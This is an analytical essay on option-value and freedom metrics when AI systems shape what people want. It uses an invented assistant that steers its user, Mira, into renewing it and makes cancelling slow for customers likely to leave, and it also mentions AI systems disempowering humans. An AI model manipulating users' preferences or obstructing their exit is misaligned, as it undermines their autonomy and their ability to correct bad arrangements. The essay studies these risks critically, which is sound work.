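# Measuring people's options when AI systems shape what they want

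## Open options and changed wants: the problem in one example

Economists and political philosophers often judge a person's situation by what the person could do, as well as by what the person ends up doing. A graduate who picks civil engineering out of a wide range of careers seems better placed than one who had no other opening, although both become engineers. Foster (2010), in *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, uses that comparison to introduce a family of measures that quantify the difference. These measures work well enough when an AI system that advises people, or acts for them, adds or removes options. But if the system leaves every option in place and changes what people want, so that nobody takes certain options any more, many of the measures show no loss.

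An *option* is something a person could in fact do or obtain if they chose to, and a person's *option set* is all of their options at a given moment. A *preference*, or want, is a person's ranking of options, which disposes them to choose one over another. An *option-value metric* scores a situation by the number or value of the options it leaves people.

In *Endogenous Preferences*, Bowles (1998) argued that markets and workplaces help form the tastes and values of the people in them, and that most economics is wrong to take preferences as given. He also argued that nobody can coherently evaluate a policy that changes preferences while ignoring the change. A preference is *endogenous* when it is partly produced by the situation or system being assessed. Bowles uses "preference" for any lasting attribute that explains why someone acts as they do, including habits and addictions. Here it means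 only a ranking, because habit needs separate treatment. His point that a preference picked up in one setting goes on explaining someone's behaviour in others still applies to this narrower sense.

Ruan (2026), in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, applies the worry to advanced AI. A system that recommends, persuades and personalises may become very good at satisfying wants it helped to produce. If so, people getting what they choose is poor evidence that they are doing well.

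### Why an unused option can be worth something

Economists argue that keeping an option open is worth something for as long as people do not know whether they will want it, even if nobody ends up taking it. The idea goes back to Weisbrod's *Collective-Consumption Services of Individual-Consumption Goods* (1964), which held that people who may or may not want a good later will pay something now to keep it available.

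Zeckhauser (1969), in *Resource Allocation with Probabilistic Individual Preferences*, disputed part of this. If the seller will later charge each buyer the most that buyer would pay, then buying brings no gain and the right to buy is worth nothing. But the right can be worth a lot if the terms are better, as Zeckhauser shows with an example. A hundred households each own a house worth $10,000 and have another $10,000 in wealth. One house burns down every year. The average loss per household is only $100, but the households dislike risk (their utility is the logarithm of their wealth), so each would pay $138.15 a year for the right to use, at no further charge, a fire engine that stops any fire at once. Together they would pay $13,815, which is more than the $12,000 the engine costs to rent. Zeckhauser points out that an insurance pool would cost less. Without insurance, though, renting the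 engine is better than letting the houses burn, even though 99 of the 100 households will not use it that year.

Part of the fire engine's value comes from dislike of risk, but option value does not depend on it. Options have value as long as a person will find out what they want before they have to choose, and can then pick accordingly. Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, formalized this idea by showing when a person who likes larger menus behaves as if uncertain about their future tastes.

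The OECD defines *quasi-option value*, a related but distinct term, as the value of the information gained by putting off an irreversible decision. This reason for waiting is less reliable when people hope to learn what they want and an AI system is shaping their wants in the meantime, because what looks like information about them may partly be the result of the system's influence.

### Mira and her assistant

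In an invented example, an AI assistant runs Mira's finances. Each year she can keep it, switch to a rival, or manage her money herself.

The set-up is realistic. *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), a study for the board of the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, reports a survey of 5,026 British adults. In it, 36% said they would definitely or probably use an AI that reviews their accounts and makes recommendations, and 20% would use one that acts on its own within goals they had set. In the United States, the investment platform Robinhood already lets customers connect their own AI agents to trade for them.

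Mira does not yet know which of the three options she will want when she makes the year's choice. The probability is 0.5 that she will want to keep the assistant, 0.3 that she will want to switch and 0.2 that she will want to manage alone. The option she prefers then is worth 10 to her, and each of the others is worth 4.

To value her option set, take each ranking she might turn out to have, find the best option in the set by that ranking, and average the results using the probabilities. Foster attributes this measure to the economist Kenneth Arrow. For a set of options A it reads

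V(A) = p₁ · max u₁(a) + p₂ · max u₂(a) + p₃ · max u₃(a)

where p₁ is the probability of the first ranking, u₁(a) is what option a is worth under it, and each maximum runs over the options in A. With all three options open, Mira gets her preferred one whatever it turns out to be:

0.5 × 10 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.2 × 10 = 10

If she could only keep the assistant, she would expect

0.5 × 10 + 0.3 × 4 + 0.2 × 4 = 7

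So the two other options add 3 points, 1.8 from the rival and 1.2 from managing alone. Each amount is the 6-point difference between a preferred and an unpreferred option, multiplied by the chance that she will want that option.

Now the assistant influences her. It might frame its yearly report so that leaving looks foolish, or it might just be pleasant to deal with. Philosophers and lawyers disagree about where persuasion ends and manipulation begins, and the arithmetic is the same either way. At the end of it Mira is certain to want "keep". No option has gone, and the rival's terms are as good as they ever were. Here is what four ways of measuring her situation make of it:

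| Measure | Before | After | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Number of options | 3 | 3 | none |
| Expected value of the set, by her wants at the time | 10 | 10 | none |
| What the two other options add, by her wants at the time | 3 | 0 | −3 |
| Expected value of what she will choose, by her earlier wants | 10 | 7 | −3 |

The first two rows would be reassuring on their own. The lower two both fall by 3, but they are different findings. The third row measures how much Mira would now lose if the other options disappeared, which is nothing, because she no longer has any use for them. This change can also be gradual. If the influence had raised her chance of wanting "keep" only to 0.9, the other two options would still have added 0.6.

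A fall in the third row also does not prove influence. If Mira had thought the matter over by herself and found that she preferred the assistant, the other options would still have dropped to 0. Foster makes the general point that once a single preference is certain, the measure gives the unchosen options no value, regardless of how the certainty came about.

The fourth row gives different values for influence and discovery. When Mira merely discovers what she wants, half the time she wants the assistant, and otherwise she wants something else and gets it, so she averages 10. Under the influence, she always ends up wanting "keep", including in the half of cases where she would otherwise have wanted to leave. By the wants she would have had in those cases, keeping the assistant is worth only 4, which lowers the average to 7. Her option set is still worth 10 by the wants she would have had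 without the influence, so the loss comes entirely from what she now chooses.

A defender of option-value metrics can fairly reply that they were never meant to detect influence, and Foster more or less makes this argument. He imagines a graduate called Jill whose choice of career goes wrong in one of three ways: society removes most careers from her set, a village chieftain presses his own preferences on her, or an official chooses for her. He holds that all of these can change how we should evaluate the result, even when Jill ends up in the career she would have chosen freely. But they concern the process of choice, and his measures concern only the opportunities. He says in a footnote that nature, the person's mother or the person might settle which preference she ends up with, and that the measure does not take into account which of them did. A good score therefore gives no assurance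 about a system that is able to influence people.

### Three reasons for staying put

Suppose that an observer has only the records, and they show Mira renewing the assistant year after year. At least three explanations fit.

She may be content. She turned out to want "keep", acted on that, and has her 10, so nothing needs to be put right.

Or she may be relying on the assistant out of habit. Her wants haven't changed, and in some years she would prefer the rival, but she renews without thinking about it. If Mira always renews, she gets 7 on average, judged by her present wants. The expected value of her option set stays at 10 because the formula assumes that people pick the best option open to them. Real customers often do not. In *Inattention Matters*, Heiss, Ornaghi and Tonin studied households choosing between two water tariffs, with simple and personalised information about what they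 would save. Many who stood to gain from switching did not switch, and the paper's model estimates that half of them were unaware of the opportunity.

The remaining explanation is that Mira's wants have changed, which can happen without deliberate manipulation by the assistant. *State dependence and alternative explanations for consumer inertia* examines why shoppers tend to keep buying the same brand of packaged goods. The tendency remained after the analysis accounted for lasting differences in taste between shoppers. The data fitted a kind of loyalty in which buying a product shifts preferences towards it, and did not fit explanations based on search effort or learning about the product. If buying a grocery brand can shift preferences in this way, talking to an assistant every day presumably can too, though choosing a brand is very different from handing over one's finances.

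These explanations call for different responses. If Mira renews out of habit, a reminder would help, as would a rule that makes her choose afresh each year with no default. Neither would help if her wants have changed, because she would look at the three options and pick the assistant again, as she would if she were simply content with it. A forced choice can expose habit, but distinguishing contentment from influence requires knowing something about what she wanted earlier or what has happened since.

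The length of the record helps less than one might expect. If Mira's wants were drawn afresh each year with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and she always followed them, she would renew five times in a row only about 3% of the time, so such a run would look suspicious. If her wants are instead set once and don't change, she would renew all five times 50% of the time.

Lock-in can produce the same records, but it works by making the other options worse. Mills notes that an AI system's stored memory of its user can improve the service and also make leaving harder. Suppose leaving takes 2 points off the value of each of Mira's alternatives, going to the rival or managing alone. When she prefers one of those alternatives, it is now worth 8, and the expected value of her set falls from 10 to 9. An option-value metric detects this drop. Mills also warns that a commercial AI interface could frame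 options to discourage switching. If the framing works by changing what customers want, the metric stays at 10.

### Preserved options as a sign of safety

One possible test of whether the arrival of powerful AI has gone badly wrong is whether people still have their options. An outcome that everyone could still leave does not look like a catastrophe. The test also doesn't require anyone to say what a good life is, and it allows for error, since people can leave an arrangement that turns out badly.

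People leave only if they want to. Mira is completely free to leave, but the chance that she will is zero. If a whole population were like her, the safeguard would still formally exist, but the correction it was supposed to allow would never happen. Ruan describes a related danger in which an AI delegate may act faithfully on a person's stated objective while gradually narrowing the person's capacity to revise it.

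The problem gets worse if, after Mira's wants have changed, the rival goes out of business and managing alone becomes impossible. A simple count of her options, which did not register the influence, does register the closure, falling from three to one. The expected value of her options, judged by her current wants, registers neither and stays at 10 throughout, so a regulator who relied on it would conclude that the closure did Mira no harm. If the closure comes first, the value falls from 10 to 7, then returns to 10 after the influence, so the metric counts the influence as a benefit worth 3.

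Not every change of wants is a loss. Bowles quotes psychologists who hold that people acquire almost all of their adult likes and dislikes, presumably from the culture around them. A test that treated every such change as a loss would condemn schooling and friendship along with manipulation. Mira may prefer the assistant because it cut her insurance bill and showed her how. Few people would then want to hold her to the odds from before she had seen it work, and the 7 in the last row of the table would be a poor guide to how she is doing. But the table would be the same if the assistant had frightened her into staying, and nothing in her option set distinguishes the two cases. To tell them apart, one has to know how her wants changed and decide which of her wants should count.

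## Thought experiments: what an open but unwanted option is worth

Political philosophers argued about a version of Mira's problem long before AI assistants existed. They ask whether locking a door makes a person less free if that person didn't want to go through it. Pettit (2009) uses the question in *The Open-Doors Model of Freedom* to compare his own view of freedom with those of Thomas Hobbes and Isaiah Berlin.

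### Which doors have to be open

Hobbes set the weakest requirement for freedom. He held that a man is free if nothing hinders him from doing what he has a will to do. His opponent John Bramhall raised the case of a man who decides against playing tennis, unaware that somebody has shut the door of the court. Hobbes answered that the shut door is no impediment until the man has a will to play. On this view, an option needs to be open only if the person has a will to take it.

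Pettit writes this view as a sum. Suppose a person can choose A or B, and let P(Int if A) be the probability that someone else would interfere if they chose A. For Hobbes, the person is more likely to be free the lower this total is:

P(A) × P(Int if A) + P(B) × P(Int if B)

Suppose A is staying in a prison cell and B is leaving it. The guard ignores prisoners who stay and stops everyone who tries to leave, and this prisoner is equally likely to choose either. The total is 0.5. If the prisoner then gives up all thought of leaving, P(B) and the total both fall to 0. By this measure the prisoner is now free, even though the guard would still stop any attempt to leave.

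Berlin (1969), in *Two Concepts of Liberty*, rejected this result. He was arguing against John Stuart Mill, who on his reading defined liberty as the ability to do what one wishes. By that definition, people who cannot get what they want could free themselves by wanting less. Berlin compared this to curing a wounded leg by cutting it off, and called the doctrine behind it a form of sour grapes. In a passage that Pettit quotes, he made freedom depend on how many doors are open, how open they are and where they lead, regardless of whether the person wants to go through them. In Pettit's notation, P(Int if A) and P(Int if B) must both be low for the person to be free, however likely the person is to choose either option. The prisoner who has stopped wanting to leave still faces a P(Int if B) of 1. Economists have since turned this kind of case into a formal test for measures of freedom.

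Pettit accepts Berlin's argument but thinks Berlin should have taken it further. Suppose every door is open, but only because a doorkeeper who could shut any of them with impunity happens to like you. Berlin would count you as free as long as the doors are open, so a person facing a hostile doorkeeper could become free by flattering him into opening them. Pettit finds this as absurd as becoming free by giving up one's wishes. His example is Nora in Ibsen's *A Doll's House*, who depends on the goodwill of her husband, Torvald. Pettit concludes that you are free only if nobody has a doorkeeper's power over you. Republican philosophers, including Pettit, call this condition *non-domination*.

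Suppose the doorkeeper never closes door B while he is friendly, would always close it if he were hostile, and has a 1% chance of turning hostile. P(Int if B) is then 0.01, so Berlin can reasonably treat the door as open. Pettit requires the probability to be low in the friendly and hostile cases separately, and door B fails this requirement because the probability is 1 in the hostile case.

Many defenders of Berlin's kind of freedom think the 0.01 already accounts for everything worth worrying about. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Positive and Negative Liberty* (2003, revised 2026), they say that people under someone's arbitrary power are less free because they are more likely to face interference, and that only this probability explains their fear. The philosopher Jonah Goldwater argues that the cases republicans describe as unfreedom without interference do involve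 interference. If these critics are right, Pettit has given good advice about protecting options but has not found a new kind of freedom.

### When the doors stay open and the wish goes

Hobbes, Berlin and Pettit all start from a door that somebody has closed or could close. In the reverse case, every door stays open and nobody would stop the person at any of them, but someone changes which door the person wants. Hobbes's total is 0 before and after the change, and both of Berlin's probabilities are 0 throughout, so the person has lost nothing by either standard.

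Berlin himself seems to reach a different verdict. Just after the remark about sour grapes, he imagines a tyrant or "hidden persuader" who conditions his subjects or customers to lose their original wishes and embrace a life he has invented for them. Berlin writes that the persuader may have made them feel free, but he has created "the very antithesis of political freedom".

It isn't clear that Berlin's appeal to open doors supports that verdict. Tyrants usually close doors as well as conditioning their subjects. If this one has, the closed doors explain why his subjects are unfree, and the conditioning only explains why they don't mind. The persuader's customers are a harder case, because they may still be able to shop wherever they like. To call them unfree, Berlin needs another reason, and he gives one earlier in the same section. Drawing on Kant, he argues that people set their own ends,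 and that conditioning them, or shaping them to somebody else's pattern, denies this even when it is for their own good.

But that reason belongs to a different question. Berlin separates *negative* liberty, the area within which others leave a person free to act, from *positive* liberty, which concerns who or what controls the person. Counting open doors measures negative liberty, while the objection to conditioning is about positive liberty. Berlin was wary of building politics on positive liberty because rulers who claim to speak for people's true selves can bully them in the name of freedom.

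He could instead say that the customers have lost something other than liberty. Elsewhere in the essay he distinguishes liberty from equality, justice and happiness, so someone who gives up liberty for equality has less liberty, even if the exchange is worthwhile. He also says that starving or illiterate people need food, medicine or schooling before they can use political rights, though the freedom they would then have is the same as that of professors and millionaires. On this reading, an open door that the customers don't want to use still counts fully as freedom, but the persuader has removed a condition for using it. This position is consistent, and it resembles Foster's defence of his measures. But a regulator who checks only whether doors are open would still miss the wrong done to the customers.

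Pettit can count influence more directly, because he lists manipulation among the ways of interfering with a choice. One person can obstruct option B, penalize it, or deceive or manipulate another into avoiding it. In terms of doors, they can lock, jam or conceal the door to B. Concealment fits deception, because if Mira's assistant never mentions the rival, she doesn't know the door is there. It fits a changed want poorly, since Mira knows where the door is and could walk through it, but doesn't care to. P(Int if B), the probability of interference if she chose B, also misses this influence, because the assistant wouldn't stop her if she chose the rival. The influence came earlier and affected whether she would choose B at all.

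Non-domination adds something here because it covers power that nobody has used. On Pettit's view, a company whose assistant could change what users want, at will and with impunity, dominates those users even if it has never done so. Neither a count of their options nor a survey of their wants would reveal this, since nothing has changed yet. In Ibsen's *A Doll's House*, Nora eventually wants to leave her husband, Torvald, and she does. If Torvald could have kept that wish from forming, he would not have needed the power to stop her from leaving. Researchers have begun to write non-domination into formulas for AI systems, and it will matter which powers those formulas cover.

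Enforcing non-domination is harder when the doorkeeper changes what people want. Pettit wants legal protection, resources and social standing to secure people against doorkeepers, but much of that protection starts with someone complaining, and a person who has come to want to stay probably won't complain the way a person behind a locked door would. Also, if a persuader changes someone's wants and then disappears, the changed wants remain even though nobody dominates that person any longer.

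A recent dispute among republicans comes close to this problem. It is never strictly impossible for other people to interfere with someone, so republicans need a way to set remote possibilities aside. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Ingham and Lovett proposed in 2019 that the possibility of a person turning hostile is ignorable if it would make no practical difference for everyone to learn that the person is not hostile. Jafarov and Huseynli objected in 2022. Suppose a husband has an unchecked ability to keep his wife in the house. She is terminally ill and deeply depressed and has no desire to leave, and everybody knows it. News of his good intentions would change nobody's behaviour, so the test makes his power ignorable, and yet he still has it. (Lovett and Ingham have published a response.)

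In that example, illness took away the wife's wish to go out. If her husband had taken it away himself, the test would have given the same answer, so he would have made his power over the door ignorable by changing what she wanted. Any test of freedom based on whether a power makes a practical difference has this problem, because a power over something that nobody wants makes very little difference.

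John Christman's account of positive liberty, which the encyclopedia also describes, addresses the changed want directly. Christman considers how a desire arose and ignores its content. A woman who wants to live by her community's strict religious rules is unfree if indoctrination or deceit produced the wish. She is free if she knew of other reasonable options, really had them and weighed them rationally. This test would distinguish an assistant that showed Mira her lower insurance bill from one that frightened her into staying. Liberals worry about what a state might do with such a test. Some think that respecting people means taking their choices at face value, and they deliberately disregard inner constraints.

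### Whether wants can be left out of the measure

Berlin dealt with the contented prisoner by taking wants out of the definition of freedom. The strictest version of his approach is the "pure negative" conception. *How Changes in One's Preferences Can Affect One's Freedom* (Carter and Kramer, 2008) defines it as the view that a person is unfree to do something if and only if other people's conduct or dispositions prevent it. The definition doesn't mention what the person wants or what the options are worth.

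Dowding and van Hees (2007) argued in *Counterfactual success and negative freedom* that leaving preferences out also produces counterintuitive results. Carter and Kramer, who defend the pure conception, take Dowding and van Hees's central claim to be that the pure conception has to let a person's preferences help determine how free she is, which it was meant to avoid.

A definition that refers to "dispositions" can make freedom depend on wants again. Imagine a guard who leaves the gate unlocked while the prisoners seem settled, but locks it when he notices that one of them longs to get out. A settled prisoner who wandered off on a whim would get away, but one who had been longing to leave for weeks would not. If the second prisoner stops wanting to leave, the guard unlocks the gate, so losing that desire has made her freer.

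Carter and Kramer reply by distinguishing direct from indirect dependence on preferences. If freedom depended *directly* on preferences, a prisoner could become freer just by wanting something else while the gate stayed locked, and they agree that this is unacceptable. Freedom depends *indirectly* on preferences if a change in what she wants leads other people to treat her differently. They hold that indirect dependence is unavoidable and unobjectionable. That seems right in the guard's case, because the lock confines the prisoner whatever the guard's reason for turning the key.

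The reply is less convenient for anyone who wants to measure freedom, as Dowding and van Hees do. Their rejoinder, *Counterfactual success again*, says they want a conception of freedom that will eventually allow comparisons between groups within a society and between whole societies. Indirect dependence makes such comparisons laborious, because the measurer has to work out how others would respond to wants that people do not currently have.

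Software can make it even more laborious. Suppose Mira's assistant makes cancelling quick for customers it predicts will stay and slow for customers it predicts will leave. An inspector who looks at her account while she is content will find that cancelling is easy, but it would become slow once she wanted to leave. Some options are open only because the person doesn't want them, and to detect this an inspector would have to try to cancel as a customer who really means to leave.

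On the pure negative view, some influence on wants may count as a loss of freedom in the same way. A persuader might stay close to Mira, notice whenever she begins to think of leaving, and always talk her out of it. His disposition to do this arguably prevents her from leaving, since her wish never lasts long enough for her to reach the door. Defenders of the view might disagree, because talking someone out of a plan does not normally count as preventing it. Either way, a persuader who changes her wants once and then goes away prevents nothing, so on this view Mira is as free as before.

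### Leaving the decision to later generations

Some writers on the long-term future apply the reasoning about open options to humanity as a whole. They are unsure whether a future with people in it will be better than one without, given how much suffering it might contain. Later generations should know more about both the facts and the ethics, and they can always decide to end civilisation if it is still going. Since extinction can never be undone, it seems best to keep civilisation going now and let them decide whether to end it or, in a narrower version of the argument, whether to settle space.

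*The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, rejects this argument on the grounds that people in a very bad future would probably lack the ability or the motive to reflect carefully and coordinate on stopping. If they had both, it is hard to see why their world would have become so bad.

An invented calculation shows how much this could matter. Count extinction as 0. Suppose the future will be good with probability 0.6 and worth 10, mildly bad with probability 0.3 and worth −5, or terrible with probability 0.1 and worth −60. If nobody can ever stop, the expected value of survival is

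0.6 × 10 − 0.3 × 5 − 0.1 × 60 = −1.5

If people in either bad future would stop before much harm is done, each of those futures counts as 0. The expected value rises to 6, so the option to stop adds 7.5. If only people in the mildly bad future would stop, the expected value is 0 and the option adds 1.5. It loses 80% of its value even though people would still use it in three out of every four bad futures. The option is worth the full 7.5 only if people pick the best option they have, as the formula for Mira's options assumes.

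The sources the post quotes give different reasons why that assumption might fail. DiGiovanni's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* (s-risks are risks of suffering on an astronomical scale) focuses on people's ability to decide and to coordinate. If people settle space before they have reflected together, the distances between their civilisations could make it very hard to act jointly, and AI systems that permanently disempower humans would take the decision away from them. In *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, Brauner and Grosse-Holz emphasise motive. They argue that only fairly unselfish people with good values would decline to settle space for moral reasons, and that such people would probably settle it decently anyway. In their view, most of the expected harm comes from indifferent or malicious agents, who would make a worse decision than people could make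 today.

The post's author says that nobody should consider raising the risk of extinction, and recommends putting some effort into making the future better if humanity survives.

Gloor, another of the writers quoted, thinks the simple version of the argument largely misses the point, but that option value still raises the importance of preventing extinction "quite a bit". Even after long reflection, there would be some risk of terrible outcomes left to reduce, and later discoveries may change how people see these risks. Gloor denies that option value makes preventing extinction a top priority for someone who gives only a small probability, such as 1–20%, to views on which creating good lives matters as much as preventing suffering. But he thinks it becomes highly relevant as that probability grows.

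A commenter fairly complains that the post's title could suggest that keeping options open is generally a bad strategy. The post's objection applies only to one option, survival, and to one group of people who would have to exercise it.

Other commenters are more pessimistic than the author. One notes that an option can have negative value, since a civilisation that survives could also lose control and produce the worst outcome. Another doubts that reflection would help much even if humans stayed in charge, because many people hold values he finds horrifying, such as a desire for retribution. He thinks the argument works best when the options are his own, but even then he might lose his ideals or become corrupt before he had to choose.

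### Being able to turn back and being disposed to

These objections conflate two properties of a situation. It is *physically reversible* if people have the means to leave it for something else, and *motivationally reversible* if they would use those means if it turned out badly. Settlers too far apart to act together may want to turn back but be unable to, whereas Mira can leave but will not.

A commenter on the post illustrates the second kind of failure by imagining AI systems that want only to fill the universe with paperclips, but first hold a long reflection on whether the paperclips should be green or blue. The systems can still change course, and they deliberate carefully, but nobody else has reason to find this reassuring.

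Correction requires that people both can leave a bad arrangement and want to, so a safeguard that improves only one of these can achieve very little. Suppose there is a 90% chance that a population can leave and, if it can, a 10% chance that it wants to. The chance that it leaves is then 9%. Guaranteeing that it can leave would raise this to 10%, while doubling the chance that it wants to would raise it to 18%.

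Physical reversibility still deserves some priority, because people sometimes regain a lost motive but may be unable to restore a destroyed option. A society has more chances than one person to regain a lost motive, since its members disagree and each generation has to form its own wants. This advantage is smaller if the same AI systems help raise the children.

A disposition to reverse a change is not always worth keeping, either. Countries that abolished slavery could physically bring it back, and it is good if hardly anyone there is disposed to. People need a disposition to turn back when things have gone badly, but they have to judge "badly" by somebody's wants. If they use the wants they have now, a society that an AI system has made content will find nothing to reverse. But if they use the wants from before the change, the abolition of slavery may count as a mistake, because many slaveholders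 never wanted it.

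## Axiomatic theory: ranking option sets by number and by preference

Economists who study freedom usually start with a few axioms that any comparison of option sets should meet, rather than with cases, and then prove which rankings meet them all. This method suits disputes like the one between Hobbes and Berlin over whether wants should count, because a proof can show what each answer implies. Côté (2021), in *Measuring Freedom, and its Value*, warns against treating this as a technical exercise, because people who disagree about how to measure freedom usually disagree about what freedom is. Economists measuring inflation, by contrast, agree on what they want to measure and argue about the best way to do it.

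Below, A ≽ B means that set A offers at least as much freedom as set B, A ≻ B means that A offers more, and A ~ B means that they offer the same amount.

### Counting options

Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, proposed three axioms:

- *Indifference between no-choice situations*: any two sets with only one option offer the same freedom.
- *Strict monotonicity*: two options offer more freedom than either of them alone.
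- *Independence*: adding the same new option to two sets, or taking a shared option away from both, does not change how they compare.

Only one ranking satisfies all three, and it goes by the number of options, written |A|:

A ≽ B if and only if |A| ≥ |B|

Mira's options illustrate the proof. {keep} and {switch} tie because each contains only one option. By independence, adding "manage alone" to both preserves the tie, so {keep, manage} ties with {switch, manage}. Strict monotonicity ranks {keep, switch} above {switch}, so by independence, adding "manage alone" to both ranks the full set of three above {switch, manage}. Repeating these steps shows that sets of equal size tie and that a larger set ranks above a smaller one.

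Foster weakened the axioms to find out which matters most. If a second option only has to leave freedom no lower, instead of raising it, the axioms allow just one more ranking, which treats all sets as equal. If we also drop the part of independence about removing options, we can count options up to some cap, say five, and ignore the rest. The result therefore depends mostly on indifference between no-choice situations, which excludes all information about what the options are like. Foster thinks this makes sense for someone who has no such information, but anyone who knows what a person prefers needs a reason to ignore it.

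If we only count options, Mira gains a fourth when a swindler offers to manage her money, and a fifth when the rival starts selling the same service under another name. Klemisch-Ahlert (1993), in *Freedom of choice*, proposed comparing the range of the options as well as their number. This should solve the problem of the duplicate service, but the swindler's offer presumably still counts because it widens the range.

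### Valuing a set by its best option

An economist who knows what Mira wants would normally value her set by the option she is going to pick. This is the *indirect utility* rule:

A ≽ B if and only if max u(a) ≥ max u(b)

Here u is the value she places on an option, and the maxima are taken over the options in A and in B. Foster derives the rule by replacing indifference between no-choice situations with a requirement that one-option sets follow the person's preferences, so {keep} ranks above {switch} exactly when she prefers keeping. He relaxes the other two axioms and adds the requirement that if A offers at least as much freedom as B and as D, it offers at least as much as B and D combined. Counting violates this requirement because a one-option set ties with each of two other one-option sets but ranks below the set that combines them.

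Under indirect utility, options a person won't choose add nothing to a set's value. Bossert, Pattanaik and Xu looked for a compromise, and one of their hybrid rankings compares sets by their best options and breaks ties by the number of options. Foster objects that such hybrids seem ad hoc until someone explains why options a person will never take should have value.

The rule also assumes that the person makes the choice and chooses well. If a mortal enemy picked from your set for you, as Foster imagines, you would value the set by its worst option, and an extra option could never help you.

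### Several possible tastes

Uncertainty about future tastes can explain why unchosen options have value. Kreps began with a person's ranking of menus, and the theorem needs two main conditions. A menu must be at least as good as any part of it. And if adding certain options to a menu brings no benefit, adding them must still bring none after the menu has grown in other ways. A complete and consistent ranking of menus meets both conditions exactly when it has the form

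V(A) = Σₛ max uₛ(a)

where s runs over a list of possible future tastes and uₛ(a) is what option a is worth under taste s.

Unlike Arrow's version for Mira, the formula has no probabilities, because choices between menus cannot separate how likely a taste is from how strong it is. The list of tastes is not unique either. *Representing preferences with a unique subjective state space* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 2001) makes it unique by using a richer set of choices. The paper also allows for people who sometimes prefer fewer options as a way to commit themselves.

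Mira could have good reason to do that. Suppose she knows that the assistant will talk her into keeping it whenever "keep" is on the menu. By her wants before the influence, the full menu is then worth 7. If she removes "keep", she will choose between the other two as she sees fit, and can expect

0.5 × 4 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.2 × 10 = 7

The two menus tie. If the chance that she would really have wanted the assistant were below 0.5, she would be better off without that option. Kreps's condition that a larger menu is never worse rules this out, so accepting it means assuming that Mira need not fear how she will choose.

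In *Notes on Effective Freedom*, Foster proposed a ranking that needs neither probabilities nor strengths of preference. List the preferences a person might turn out to have, R₁ to Rₘ. Then

A ≽ B if and only if, for every Rⱼ, some option in A is at least as good by Rⱼ as every option in B

The best option in a set can differ from one preference to another. Foster's example is Kamala, a Bollywood fan who on some nights wants dancing without fights and on others wants fights without dancing. She ranks the films in opposite orders in these two moods. A choice between the best dance film and the best fight film gives her more effective freedom than a choice between two films in the middle, because in either mood she prefers one of the first two films to both of the middle ones. Often neither set is better under every preference, and the ranking then leaves the two sets unordered.

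The ranking depends heavily on which preferences the list includes. If it includes only one, effective freedom is the same as indirect utility, which therefore suits an observer who knows exactly what a person wants. If it includes every logically possible preference, one set ranks above another only if it contains all of the other's options and more. Foster's way of settling the remaining cases then gives Pattanaik and Xu's count, which therefore suits an observer who knows nothing about what the person wants.

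Foster settles those cases by counting every option that a set can match or beat, whatever the person turns out to want. While Mira might still want any of her three options, {keep} scores 1. Once she is certain to want "keep", it scores 3 because she ranks nothing above it, even if the assistant caused her to want it.

### How Bob's loss disappears

Costella (2023), in *Adaptive preferences, self-expression and preference-based freedom rankings*, gives a simple case where this goes wrong. Bob would rather be a doctor than a farmer, and he can become either. Then a new government bans medical education, and Bob comes to prefer farming. His new preference is *adaptive*, meaning it shifted away from an option because that option closed.

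Costella tests the case on a ranking by Puppe and Xu (2010), in *Essential Alternatives and Freedom Rankings*. They call an option *essential* to a set if the person would have less freedom without it. To compare A and B, pool their options, find the essential ones in the pool, and count how many of those each set contains:

A ≽ B if and only if #[E(A ∪ B) ∩ A] ≥ #[E(A ∪ B) ∩ B]

E(A ∪ B) stands for the essential options in the pool, and # for the number of options. If every option is essential, the rule is the counting rule, and if only one best option is ever essential, it is indirect utility. Puppe and Xu show that between these two cases the ranking can be cyclic. A set of three options can rank above a set of two, and that set of two above a single option. The single option can then rank above the original three because they add nothing once it is available.

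Costella first treats an option as essential if Bob ranks it best in the pool, which contains both careers, doctor and farmer. Bob's set is C₁ = {doctor, farmer} before the ban and C₂ = {farmer} afterwards.

| | By Bob's old preferences | By Bob's new preferences |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Best career in the pool | doctor | farmer |
| Essential options in C₁ | 1 | 1 |
| Essential options in C₂ | 0 | 1 |
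| Result | C₁ ≻ C₂ | C₁ ~ C₂ |

The two columns compare the same sets. Only medicine counts under Bob's old preferences, and the ban has removed it. Under his new ones, only farming counts, and he has that both before and after the ban, so the ranking implies that the ban did not reduce his freedom. Berlin's complaint about sour grapes is an objection to this kind of conclusion. Some people, including Stoics and Buddhists, think that giving up a desire can liberate a person, but Costella notes that most philosophers in this field refuse to call that freedom because doing so could hide oppression.

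### Reasonable preferences

One way to avoid the result is to ask which careers a reasonable person might want, instead of which one Bob wants. Jones and Sugden suggested this in 1982, and Sugden, Nehring and Puppe, and Pattanaik and Xu (in 1998) developed it. In one version, which Rommeswinkel (2021) sets out in *Measuring Freedom in Games*, the score is

F(A) = the number of options in A that at least one reasonable preference ranks best in A

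Preferring medicine and preferring farming both seem reasonable, so C₁ scores 2 and C₂ scores 1 however Bob's wants have changed. Mira's swindler no longer counts as an option, because no reasonable preference would rank him first.

It is hard to decide which preferences are reasonable. Some writers want an objective standard. Others would include the preferences a person might hold in future, those of the person's social group, or those held by a large enough share of society. Costella reports that none of these definitions has won general agreement. A standard based on what other people want also seems unreliable if AI systems advise most of them. If assistants like Mira's persuade nearly everyone to stay, the rival will no longer count, by that standard, as an option that a reasonable person might choose.

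Binder's 2019 proposal starts from the person's own deeper values or identities. It ranks one option above another only if none of those values favours the opposite order, and it accepts as reasonable every complete ranking consistent with this partial one. Suppose Bob values healing people, which favours medicine, and working outdoors, which favours farming. These values conflict, so either order of the two careers is reasonable, and medicine still counts after he comes to prefer farming. If all his values favoured farming, only one order would be reasonable, and the ban would again count as no loss to him.

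Costella's objections to this version are practical. Bob would have to know his deeper values and how each of them ranks the careers, which is demanding. An outside observer would find it even harder to get that information.

### What an unchosen option lets a person express

Costella answers that Bob's current preferences are good enough if we stop counting only the best option. Following the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, she values freedom partly because people express what they care about by choosing, which requires having an alternative to turn down. For example, Bob expresses more by becoming a doctor if he could have been a farmer instead.

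Not every extra option helps. On Costella's account, an unchosen option adds to self-expression if it meets three conditions:

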